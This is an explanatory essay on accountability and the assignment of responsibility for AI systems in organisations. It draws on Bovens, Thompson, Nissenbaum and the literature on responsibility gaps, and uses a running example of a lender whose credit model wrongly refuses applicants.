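# Accountability for AI Systems and the Assignment of Responsibility Within Organisations

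## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Holding someone accountable for an AI system means making the people and organisations that build or use it explain and justify what they did to someone who can question them, judge their answers and see that consequences follow. Political scientists developed the concept for ministers and government agencies, while lawyers and philosophers contributed the related ideas of liability and blame. Organisations now let AI systems decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job or parole. When such a decision goes wrong, the person affected usually faces an organisation in which many people each did a small part of the work, and often a second organisation that supplied the software. This makes it hard to identify who should answer for the decision, even before anyone examines the model.

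A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to decide on personal loans. It bought the system from an outside firm, the developer. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A data team at the lender assembled ten years of repayment records and, to save time, coded every gap in a borrower's employment as unemployment. The developer's engineers trained the model on those records, and one of its testers found the error rate acceptable. The lender's head of lending chose the score below which the system refuses an applicant, and an analyst in its risk department approved the model. Loan officers tell applicants about refusals but cannot change them. The chief risk officer reports on the system to the chief executive, and the board approved the move to automated lending. The system now refuses people who would have repaid, many of them back at work after parental leave or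 a long illness, and one of them wants to know who will answer for the refusal.

### Bovens's definition

AI researchers have mostly taken their definition of accountability from a study of the European Union, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a way to test whether a public body answers to anyone at all, and found that people were using the word "accountability" for transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. He narrowed it to a relationship with seven elements. There must be (1) an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes the account. The actor must be (2) obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its conduct. The forum must be able to (5) ask questions and (6) reach a judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

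Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that a gap in her employment lowered her score. She learns how the model reached its output, but not what any person did, which is what the fourth element concerns. Maranke Wieringa's *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), a review that began with 242 articles and used Bovens's definition to organise them, makes this point about technical explanations generally. Someone can see how a system works without knowing why anybody thought it good enough to use, who chose its specifications, or why they chose them.

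Suppose next that the lender publishes a yearly report on its use of AI. Even if the report is candid about the coding of employment gaps, its readers have no means of pressing the lender on it. Bovens also requires an account to a specific forum, which rules out information for the public at large. An apology from the chief executive fails for a similar reason if she reads it out and leaves. It comes much closer to accountability if she has to make it before reporters who can question her, because Bovens counts having to render account in front of television cameras as a consequence in itself.

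All seven elements are present when a financial regulator summons the chief risk officer, asks why the data team coded the gaps as it did, follows up on the answers, and has the power to fine the lender. They are present even if the regulator clears the lender, because the actor only needs to be at risk of consequences. A board that calls in the head of lending and could dismiss her is also a forum.

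How often the actor must report is less settled. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Bovens requires the actor to update the forum regularly, whereas the political scientist Staffan Lindberg lets the forum demand an account at any time. This contrast seems exaggerated, because Bovens's own examples include officials whom a parliament or court calls in only after a disaster, and none of his seven elements sets a timetable.

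A more serious difficulty with the obligation arises when the lender denies that it owes anyone an explanation. Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, takes Bovens to mean that actor and forum must share the belief that an account is due. In that case an actor could escape accountability by rejecting the demand, and nobody could be said to defy it. She proposes treating accountability as a social practice, which may be well established or only partly established. A consumer group that keeps asking lenders for reasons can help to create the expectation that lenders give them. Her objection applies more to some of Bovens's wording (he writes that the actor must "feel obliged to come forward") than to his definition, since a lender with a statutory duty to give reasons has that duty whatever its directors believe. Where no statute or contract settles whether the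 lender has such a duty, her idea of a partly established practice seems the better description.

Once a relationship passes the test, Bovens classifies it using four questions. The first is to whom the actor must give an account. His forums are political, legal, administrative (auditors, inspectors, regulators), professional and social, and their different demands create what he calls the problem of many eyes. The regulator asks whether the refusals were lawful, the shareholders ask about bad debts, and a patients' charity asks what happens to people who have been ill. Lowering the cut-off score might satisfy the charity but alarm the shareholders.

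The next question is who should appear as the actor. A forum can call the organisation as a legal person, its head on behalf of everybody below, any member on behalf of the whole, or each individual for his or her own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the fairest for punishment, but it faces the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The account itself may concern money, procedure or the product. Finally, Bovens asks why the actor gives an account. The lender's relation to the regulator is vertical, because the regulator has formal power over it. Its relation to a charity is horizontal if it enters talks by choice. Its relation to an ombudsman is diagonal if the ombudsman cannot compel it but reports to a ministry that can.

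Wieringa's review applies these questions to algorithms, where identifying the actor is more complicated. Besides the level a forum examines (individual, team, department or firm), it matters whether a person decided on the system, developed it or used it, and an outside developer is another possible actor. The user's degree of control also matters. Some systems act only with a person's consent, some act unless a person stops them, and some act with no human oversight at all. The lender's officers use a system of the last kind, so they can account for how they spoke to the applicant but for very little else. Wieringa adds that a single account at the end is not enough, because the important choices are spread across planning, design, testing and maintenance. In the lender's case, employment gaps were coded before the developer's engineers had written any software.

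### Virtue and mechanism

*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates two uses of the word. As a virtue, accountability is a quality that people praise in an organisation, close to openness, fairness and a sense of responsibility. As a mechanism, it is the relationship between actor and forum. A lender that advertises "accountable AI" probably means the virtue. Bovens cites a survey of bills put before the United States Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, but few of them used the word much after that, and even fewer defined it.

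An organisation can have accountability as a virtue without having it as a mechanism, and vice versa. A scrupulous lender might treat every applicant well although nobody could call it to account, and a careless one might answer to three regulators. Bovens describes a deficit of the virtue as bad behaviour and a deficit of the mechanism as a gap in the set of forums that can hold an actor to account. Someone looking for the first would study how the lender treats applicants, while someone looking for the second would ask whom its chief risk officer answers to. The mechanism is more useful for assigning responsibility inside an organisation because one can check whether it exists, whereas people disagree about what virtuous conduct is, and the standard varies with the role and the period.

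### Transparency, control and the senses of "responsible"

Transparency is the notion that people most often mistake for accountability. Johnson found that people debating algorithms frequently equate the two, reasoning that if the problem is a model nobody can see into, the solution must be to open it up. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the view of Bovens's followers that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but do not amount to it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) extends this idea to records, arguing that any record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. The data team's notes on employment gaps would be such a record, but they don't help the applicant if no forum has access to them.

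Bovens argues that control is broader than accountability, since it includes orders, budgets and incentives that steer conduct in advance without anyone having to justify anything. He therefore objects to some political scientists' definition of an accountable agent as one whom a principal can control. For example, a board controls its head of lending when it forbids automatic refusals above a certain loan size, but it holds her to account when it asks her afterwards why refusals doubled.

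The word "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O": causal, role, legal and moral, with the moral sense divided in two.

| Sense | What it takes | Who might qualify at the lender |
|---|---|---|
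| Causal responsibility | Being a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome | The data team, the engineers, the head of lending, the AI system |
| Role responsibility | Having a task, a moral duty or a legal duty that goes with one's position | The risk analyst, whose job is to check models |
| Legal liability | Meeting the conditions of a legal rule | Most likely the lender as a company |
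| Moral attributability | Causing the outcome by one's own choice, when one could reasonably have foreseen it | The head of lending, if she had seen the error figures |
| Moral accountability | All of this, and also falling short of a duty or of a proper standard of care | The head of lending, if she kept the cut-off regardless |

The causal test is deliberately loose. The employment coding, the training and the cut-off score were together enough to produce the refusal, and the other two would not have been enough without the coding. The data team was therefore a cause, and so, for the same reason, were the engineers and the head of lending. This does not yet show that any of them was at fault. Porter and colleagues stress that causation is necessary for liability and moral responsibility but never sufficient, and they mention that England's health service advises its incident investigators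 to avoid the word "cause" because people hear blame in it.

A role can also be badly designed. Porter and colleagues want role responsibilities to be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the lender gave its risk analyst two days to check the model and had her report to a manager whose bonus depended on the launch date, her job description does little to show that she is to blame for missing the error. The fault may lie partly with whoever designed the job.

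The separation between liability and blame is most visible in the law. Negligence requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the duty's scope. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, however careful its directors were, and strict criminal liability requires no guilty state of mind. The lender might therefore have to pay even if nobody there deserves blame.

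Porter and colleagues' term "moral accountability" invites confusion with Bovens's relationship, and blameworthiness is a better name for it. Their "attributability" lies closer to answerability, being someone of whom others can rightly demand reasons. They hold that it is reasonable to ask a person's reasons for an outcome that he or she brought about voluntarily and with foresight, at fault or not. (Some philosophers would put the demand even to people who had neither control nor foresight.)

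Accountability in Bovens's sense does not correspond to any one of these. The chief risk officer may have to face the regulator over a model she never touched. A member of the data team who knew that the coding was wrong is plainly to blame, yet may never have to answer to a forum. Often the forum does not know who was at fault when it begins, and finds out from the account. There is a case for deliberately keeping blame and accountability separate. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* contrasts everyday praise and blame with accountability frameworks, which are rule-governed systems that an institution runs to reward or sanction particular behaviour, and argues that such frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot. A lender could require the head of lending to answer for every model above a certain size without first deciding that she is a bad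 person.

Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but they assign it no further responsibility, because AI systems are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Johnson argues that an algorithm cannot be the accountable actor because it cannot hold beliefs or obligations, explain itself, respond to questioning or face consequences. Part of that list has become outdated since 2022, because language models now produce fluent explanations and answer follow-up questions about them. The other reasons still hold. A forum cannot make a model behave by threatening to switch it off, whereas the people who chose the model have something to lose.

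### Preconditions, features and goals

Bovens had public officials in mind. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, reworks the concept for AI. The paper responds to European policy documents that sometimes treat accountability as a principle, sometimes treat it as a set of practices such as audits, and sometimes leave it undefined. It defines accountability as a form of answerability with three preconditions. First, the actor and the forum must recognise the authority involved, usually because somebody delegated a task to the actor. Otherwise, the actor reports only voluntarily. Second, the forum must be able to interrogate the actor, because accountability requires answering to someone else. Third, the arrangement must limit the actor's power to do as it pleases with the delegated task.

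The first precondition fits the head of lending, to whom the board delegated a task. It fits the applicant less well, since she delegated nothing to the lender. Novelli and colleagues note that the party who delegates and the party who receives the account can differ, but set the difference aside for simplicity. The difference matters a good deal in AI. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, often with courts to settle disputes over harm. Without that third party, a lender and its regulator could agree on a fine that does nothing for the refused applicants.

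Bovens asks four questions, while Novelli and colleagues list seven features of accountability: context, range (what the account is about), agent, forum, standards, process and implications. In their example, a bank that uses AI (agent) answers to a customer (forum) for its creditworthiness algorithm (range) when granting a loan (context). The customer requests an explanation (process) on the ground that the data were discriminatory (standard), and may obtain a revision (implications). Strictly, discriminatory data are the alleged fault, and the standard would be a rule against discrimination. Standards are the list's most useful addition, because in practice there may be none to apply.

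A lender's AI system can wrongly turn away creditworthy people, but no law prescribes a general error rate for such systems, as Wieringa points out, and what is acceptable depends on the use. Johnson compares the collapse of a bridge, where investigators can hold each party to known norms for making beams, installing them and calculating loads. She found hardly any such norms for choosing training data or deciding that a model is accurate enough. Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, concludes that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles that people have already settled, and that no theory of accountability can supply those principles. He allows that it can still expose egregious wrongdoing where norms are in dispute, and that requiring people to give accounts may help regulators write better norms. Legislators have since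 supplied some norms. Porter and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires producers of high-risk systems to assess their conformity before deployment.

Novelli and colleagues also name four goals that an accountability regime can serve: compliance, report, oversight and enforcement. Compliance binds the actor to standards, here perhaps a rule that a lender may not count parental leave against an applicant. Report means recording and explaining conduct. Oversight means examining information, gathering evidence and evaluating what the actor did, and enforcement determines the consequences for the actor. Policymakers tend to stress some of these goals and neglect others. Before anything has gone wrong, they emphasise compliance and advance checks, which Novelli and colleagues call the proactive use of accountability and find dominant in the AI Act. After a harm, they emphasise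 report and enforcement. The refused applicant needs this reactive kind of accountability, which a lender may not have prepared for even if it passed every check before launch.

### Sanctions and purposes

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Novelli and colleagues take a position in between, holding that a regime that lacks one of the four goals, including enforcement, is still an accountability regime, though only a surrogate for a full one. Their example is global politics, where no central government exists to impose penalties. They also quote a business ethics writer who goes further than Bovens and thinks the purely coercive kind,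 punishment without any exchange of reasons, better deserves to be called accountability.

Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanction" because "sanction" would leave out rewards and exclude ombudsmen, who often get results without formal powers. He counts bad publicity as a consequence. Read generously, that admits almost any forum, since almost any questioning can embarrass. This weakens his own reason for doubting that panels of citizens and clients are full accountability mechanisms, which is that they often lack the power to judge and sanction. A workable test is whether the actor could lose something that it cannot protect simply by ending the questioning. If the lender sets up a customer panel, picks its members and can dissolve it, the panel fails. If the panel can publish its findings or refer them to the regulator, it has a fair claim to pass.

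How severe the consequences should be depends on what the accountability is for, and Bovens distinguishes three purposes. The democratic purpose is popular control. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers and officials, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. The constitutional purpose is to check concentrations of power and prevent their abuse, through courts, auditors and other independent bodies. The third purpose is learning, since regular feedback pushes an organisation to find its errors and improve.

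Only the last two purposes apply easily to a private lender. Its chain of delegation runs from shareholders through the board to the staff, so an account that satisfies everyone in the chain can leave out the people the system refused. For them the constitutional purpose matters more, and it requires an independent regulator with powers to investigate and penalties large enough to deter.

The purposes can conflict even in government. When judges strike down a law, they check power but also limit what elected representatives can decide. Bovens also warns that too much emphasis on integrity and controlling corruption can lead to a proceduralism that makes organisations less able to reflect on what they do. In his 2010 paper, he adds that learning needs a process that is relatively "safe" for everyone in it, or defensive routines take over. He also reports scholars' concern that officials under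 frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work. At the lender, the risk analyst who signed off the model is the person best placed to discover the wrongful refusals. A regulator intent on deterrence would want her name and emails, and if she expects that, she has good reason not to rerun the test.

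## Why is it hard to find the responsible person in a large organisation?

Suppose the regulator gets the risk analyst's emails anyway. They show that she approved a model that another firm had built, from records that a different team had coded, for a launch that the board had already agreed to. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, and he objected that a policy is seldom one person's work, though other writers on political ethics tended to picture an official facing a dilemma alone. He rejected the two usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everybody, and proposed to judge officials personally, by what they had caused and whether they had acted knowingly and freely.

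The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to software in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, she argued that when a program takes over people's work, the people who used to answer for that work can disappear, and any resulting harm begins to look like the victim's bad luck. She found many hands at four levels. No one person in the company makes all the decisions about the software. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, and some parts come from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may itself be at fault.

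### Three problems under one name

Writers use "many hands" for three different difficulties, which need different remedies. Bovens describes the one an outsider faces. Decisions pass through many people, new committee members adopt the habits they find on arrival, and people leave before their ideas turn out badly, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The refused applicant faces this difficulty because she has never heard of the data team. But the lender's head of data could probably find out in an afternoon who wrote the rule about employment gaps. The applicant lacks access, and a regulator who can demand documents can get it for her.

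Sometimes nobody inside the organisation knows who is responsible either. Thompson (2017) returned to this problem in *Designing Responsibility*, using three disasters, including the 2010 explosion of a BP drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. Managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed, and supervisors had ignored early warnings about equipment. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge of it. Demanding documents is little use if nobody settled or wrote down who was to decide. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, Martin van Hees considers a related case, in which particular people are responsible but the evidence to identify them is missing or too expensive to gather, and looks for a procedure that would reveal the truth.

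The hardest case for a philosopher is one in which the record is complete and everyone's share is small. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a case where one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome, but none of the individuals in it (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*). Matthew Braham and van Hees call a situation with no responsible individual a responsibility void, and distinguish it from fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The lender looks more like the fragmented case, since the data team is responsible for the coding and the head of lending for the cut-off score, but nobody is responsible for the thousands of refusals taken together.

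Thompson thinks people give up looking for the responsible person too early. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the risk analyst may use it, so may the colleague who would have signed in her place, and so on until nobody in the department is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if, with no other sufficient action present, the outcome would not have happened without it. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to find who is responsible for thousands of wrongful refusals, but quite easy to find who decided not to test the model on people with employment gaps. Ignorance is often a poor excuse as well. To be responsible, an executive who rewards speed need only have foreseen that some kind of shortcut was likely, not this particular one.

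Thompson admits, however, that after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can still exceed the sum of what the individuals did wrong. Narrowing the outcome, as he advises, makes it possible to find people to question, but partly by changing what they are asked to answer for. A person who skipped the test is not responsible for every refusal just because they skipped it.

Michael Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, rejects the inference that nobody is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. In his view, it wrongly assumes that responsibility depends only on who contributed, when engineers can also take responsibility, and routinely do. The lender's head of data could sign for the records, whoever coded them. This would give the applicant someone who must answer for the records and perhaps pay. It helps less with blame, because the head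 of data may have been careful, and signing would not change that.

### One error and four barriers

Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote in 2022 with A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer, revises all four for machine learning. The lender's coding of employment gaps shows how the barriers combine.

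To build a model, somebody must first decide what it should predict and from which data. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had an employment gap. Of these, 700 had lost a job, and 20 per cent of them defaulted. The other 300 had been ill or on parental leave, and 4 per cent of them defaulted. The data team gave all 1,000 the same code. The model cannot distinguish the two groups from that code, so, other things being equal, it assigns every borrower in both groups a default risk of about 15 per cent.

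The developer's engineers then choose a type of model, train many versions and keep the one with the best overall accuracy. If the test covers 50,000 borrowers, misjudging all 288 people who had been ill or on leave and repaid lowers accuracy by only about 0.6 of a percentage point, so the tester sees an acceptable figure. The head of lending, who has never seen the coding rule, sets the cut-off at a risk of 10 per cent, which turns a crude estimate into a refusal. After the launch, staff check whether the system behaves as the tests led them to expect, and it does. Later repayments don't expose the error either, because people who were refused have no loan to repay.

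Many people were clearly involved here, and the 2022 paper points out that this also makes it harder to tell who is owed an account. The coding raised the risk of refusal for everyone with a gap, but only some of them applied and were refused a loan. A forum has to decide whether the lender must answer to the whole group or only to those it refused.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming, for which nobody is to blame. In 1996 this was often an obvious excuse. The revision concedes that it has become more plausible, because any model that learns from data will make some mistakes, and engineers distrust one that appears to make none. The employment coding was avoidable, since a team chose it to save time, but an outsider could not tell a refusal it caused from one that any statistical model might have produced. Which errors count as unavoidable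 also changes, because once tools exist that would catch an error, failing to use them starts to look negligent.

Staff can blame the computer instead. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intent. Machine learning can also give staff a mathematical excuse for errors. In the 2022 paper's example, engineers promise that a system will detect tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, and it does. They can then describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent, although people decided that 6 per cent was good enough. Developers also tend to blame randomness when training the same model on the same data in a different order noticeably changes how well it finds tumours.

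Ownership without liability is the most deliberate barrier. The developer may claim its model is a trade secret when an independent auditor asks to see it, yet disclaim liability for it in the terms of service. It may also blame the user, as the 2022 paper says happened with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system. The paper favours strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. The applicant could then be compensated without anyone first tracing the coding rule, but this would not settle who inside the firm should have caught it.

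None of these barriers is inevitable. According to the 2022 paper, many researchers traced discrimination by algorithms to biased data and came to expect developers to correct for it. They could have treated it as a bug or as an inherent property of the models.

### Hands outside the firm

The lender's developer probably relied on other companies too. It may have adapted a general model from a larger company, bought records from a data broker and rented its testing tools. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such arrangements as a graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and each arrow runs from a component to something an organisation made from it. A firm normally knows which components went directly into its own, but little about what those components were made from. If the larger company had also trained the general model on the broker's records, the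 developer might never find out, and its product could make overconfident predictions about the people in those records.

In an ordinary supply chain, one can often take the product apart and find the faulty piece. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare such modular parts to Lego bricks, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Given only the finished model, nobody can reliably separate what each supplier contributed. Involving suppliers can therefore make responsibility hard to trace for insiders as well as for outsiders who lack access. The lender, the developer and the broker could all open their files and still not know whose contribution produced a given refusal.

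Explanations also become less reliable when firms build on each other's models. A common way to explain a score is to estimate how much it would move if each input changed slightly. A firm that cannot probe its supplier's model has to combine the supplier's estimates with its own using the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects at each step, along with any errors in the estimates. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues proved that, for a straight chain of *d* models, the expected squared error at the end is at most C^(*d*−1) times the error at the start, plus a term for the errors added on the way. C depends on how noisy the estimates are and how sharply the models react to their inputs. If C is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

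They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data, with 50 runs of 100 cases each, and compared the combined explanations with those made by someone who could query the whole chain. The two sets of explanations differed more as the chains became longer and wider. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about herself to reverse the decision. The networks were too simple to show how large the effect is in real lending, but an applicant who asks several firms for reasons could clearly receive a sincere but misleading answer.

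Control, like knowledge, is spread across organisations. If the developer updates its model, the lender's refusals can double overnight although nobody at the lender changed anything, and the lender may be unable to reverse the update. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) calls the situation that tends to follow a "nobody's fault" environment. The deploying firm blames the supplier's changes, the supplier says that the deployer integrated the product badly, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next. Both firms may sincerely believe what they say. Contracts could assign responsibility in advance, but a few large companies supply the most capable models, and a small customer may have to accept terms in which the supplier disclaims responsibility.

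### Accountability sinks

Nobody may be answerable for a harm even when few people were involved. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement, such as a fixed rule or an automated decision, that leaves nobody answerable for the result. In one of his examples, staff of the airline KLM at Schiphol airport in 1999 killed 440 squirrels in a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy, and the people who wrote it had not anticipated a shipment of live squirrels.

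The lender has created an accountability sink. Its loan officers hear the applicant's complaint but cannot change the decision, and the complaint never reaches the head of lending, who could. For Davies, this broken connection matters as much as the lack of anyone to blame, because an organisation that cuts itself off from the people it affects also loses the information it needs to notice that something is wrong. Fixed rules do make it harder for an officer to favour a friend or turn away someone he dislikes, and they spare junior staff from arguments they have no authority to settle. The lender could keep those benefits and still restore accountability by letting officers send doubtful refusals to a named person with the power to reverse them.

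### Whom should the forum call?

A forum faced with the problem of many hands still has to call somebody to account. Bovens's four strategies, introduced in the previous section, give very different results when applied to the same faulty release. Suppose the developer has sent its customers a new version of the loan model, in which an engineer set the software to read a blank employment field as zero years in work. A tester reported that refusals had doubled in her sample. The product manager released the version anyway because a contract fixed the date, and the chief executive heard nothing about the problem. A regulator with authority over the developer is now investigating.

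The corporate strategy is to fine the company without establishing who did what. This is quick, and the company has more money than any of its staff. Thompson observes that a fine can compensate and deter whether or not one thinks a company can be a moral agent. He objects to stopping there because individuals ultimately bear the cost, and they may not be the ones responsible. The fine for the release might reduce shareholders' returns and engineers' bonuses while the product manager moves to a better job. The strategy may also not be fully available against public bodies. When Bovens wrote in 2007, most European countries gave public bodies some immunity from criminal liability, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted such liability for both central and local government.

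The hierarchical strategy starts with the chief executive, who must question the head of product, who questions the product manager. Each middle manager is an actor towards the person above and a forum for the person below. This gives the regulator one person who has to obtain the answers, which is valuable at the start of an inquiry. Punishing the chief executive on this basis is often unfair, as in this case, where the tester's warning stopped two levels below her. The strategy is ineffective as a basis for punishment if she announces that she takes full responsibility and nothing happens to her. It also does not reach outside the firm, because she cannot order the supplier of the general model to explain itself.

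Under the collective strategy, the regulator may pick any member of the company and hold that person answerable for all of it. It could pick the tester, the only person who raised the alarm. Bovens rejects the strategy for most organisations for similar reasons. In the fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, it would have treated a director who ordered secret accounts the same as a statistician who merely processed data. He allows it for small bodies that decide together, such as cabinets. If a release committee of five had voted for the new version, it would be reasonable to make each member answer for the vote, at least if dissenters could have recorded their disagreement.

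Under individual accountability, which Bovens considers the fairest basis for punishment, the product manager gets most of the blame, the engineer a little and the tester none. But the regulator can reach this result only if somebody kept the tester's report and can show who read it. The strategy therefore works best where a profession already records each person's work, as in Bovens's example of disciplinary tribunals for doctors. It also leaves Thompson's remainder, because one manager's bad decision about a date seems small compared with thousands of refused loans.

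A regulator can combine these approaches by fining the company so that the applicants receive compensation, making the chief executive give the account, and reserving personal penalties for people whose own conduct deserves them. On Thompson's argument, it should not avoid individuals altogether for the sake of peace. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 did so deliberately, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart. Its report therefore contained findings such as "Information was not shared", which left anyone redesigning the agencies unable to tell which office had failed to share it. Thompson does not insist that an inquiry publish names, but the inquiry needs to know who took each decision and what else that person could have done in order to distinguish a bad decision from a badly designed job.

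## Can an AI system cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

The lender's wrongful refusals began with the data team's mistake over employment gaps. Some philosophers believe that AI can cause harm even when an inquiry with perfect records would find no such mistake. Suppose the lender corrects its records and buys a new model, which retrains itself every month on the latest repayments. The developer tests it thoroughly, and the lender's staff check it on schedule. Then a computer fault at a bank delays its customers' payments by a week. The model learns to associate this bank with late payment, and it refuses several hundred of its customers before anyone notices.

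Those refusals fall into a responsibility gap if nobody deserves blame for them but someone ought to be responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people firmly feel there should be. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because nobody can reasonably expect a person to be responsible.

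### Control, knowledge and machines that learn

The usual argument for gaps comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer's manual sets out what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it, and by using it as instructed the operator accepts responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns upsets this division because no manual can list what it will do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued along similar lines about autonomous weapons in 2007, and stressed that nobody can punish a machine. Together, their arguments run as follows:

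1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. Neither of them therefore deserves blame for the harm that results.
4. The machine cannot take the blame, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
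5. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm all the same.

Matthias supports the claim about learning by comparing ways of making software. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program, find an error and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so engineers can only test it on sample inputs. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour may change after the test. It may also learn by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable. In one of his examples, an executive misses an important meeting because a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves him waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but cannot predict from this who will be stuck on a given morning.

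This argument fits some systems much better than others. The lender's first model did not change after training, so anyone could have tested it on people with employment gaps. The model that retrains itself is more like the lift. Even for the lift, Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. This concession matters because it shifts attention from the machine's decision to the human decision to sell or use the machine, which people normally do control.

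Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Sparrow was willing to give them up, at least in war. He held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the crimes committed in it, so he opposed weapons for whose actions nobody could be responsible.

### Four gaps

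In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, only one of which concerns blame. They argue that large organisations can produce these gaps even when they use little AI, or none that learns.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | A crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented | Nobody foresaw what the bank's fault would teach the model |
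| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient | A loan officer cannot explain a refusal |
| Public accountability | Explanations that public agents owe to a public forum | A government that relies on a private firm's AI system | A state-owned lender cannot explain its refusals to parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to meet it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | The developer's engineers think only about accuracy |

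They use "culpability" to mean blameworthiness and "moral accountability" to mean something close to answerability. Their "public accountability" resembles Bovens's relationship between an actor and a forum, but applies only to public bodies.

The distinction helps explain why popular remedies fall short. Software that explains the model's scores might let a loan officer tell the bank's customers what went wrong, but it would not show that anyone was to blame. Strict liability would compensate the customers, but the developer's engineers might still think only about accuracy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call faith in such single remedies "solutionism". They want organisations to design people and machines together for "meaningful human control", so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it.

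Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong under one name, since they have different causes and fixing the others can leave the gap in blame unresolved. This seems right as a matter of definition. But the gap in active responsibility may be the most useful of the four for a manager, because she can address it before any harm occurs.

### Does ordinary negligence cover these cases?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues that blame does not require control at the moment of harm. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he knew that one was possible, was able to weigh the risk, and chose to drive. The owner of a self-driving car is in a similar position. She cannot know which cyclist the car might hit, but she can know that it might hit one, and if she has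 not considered that risk, she should have.

Da Silva reports a bolder version from the philosopher Königs, who calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". On this view, harm that seems to be nobody's responsibility usually comes from the recklessness or malice of the people who develop or use the system.

Although the lender could not have known that a particular bank's computers would fail, it could have known that a model which retrains itself on unusual data may start refusing the wrong people. Thompson's standard did not require it to foresee more than that. If the lender had no alarm for a sudden rise in refusals among one group of customers, it was probably negligent, and there is no gap in responsibility. Many real cases are likely to turn out this way once somebody looks at the decision to deploy the system.

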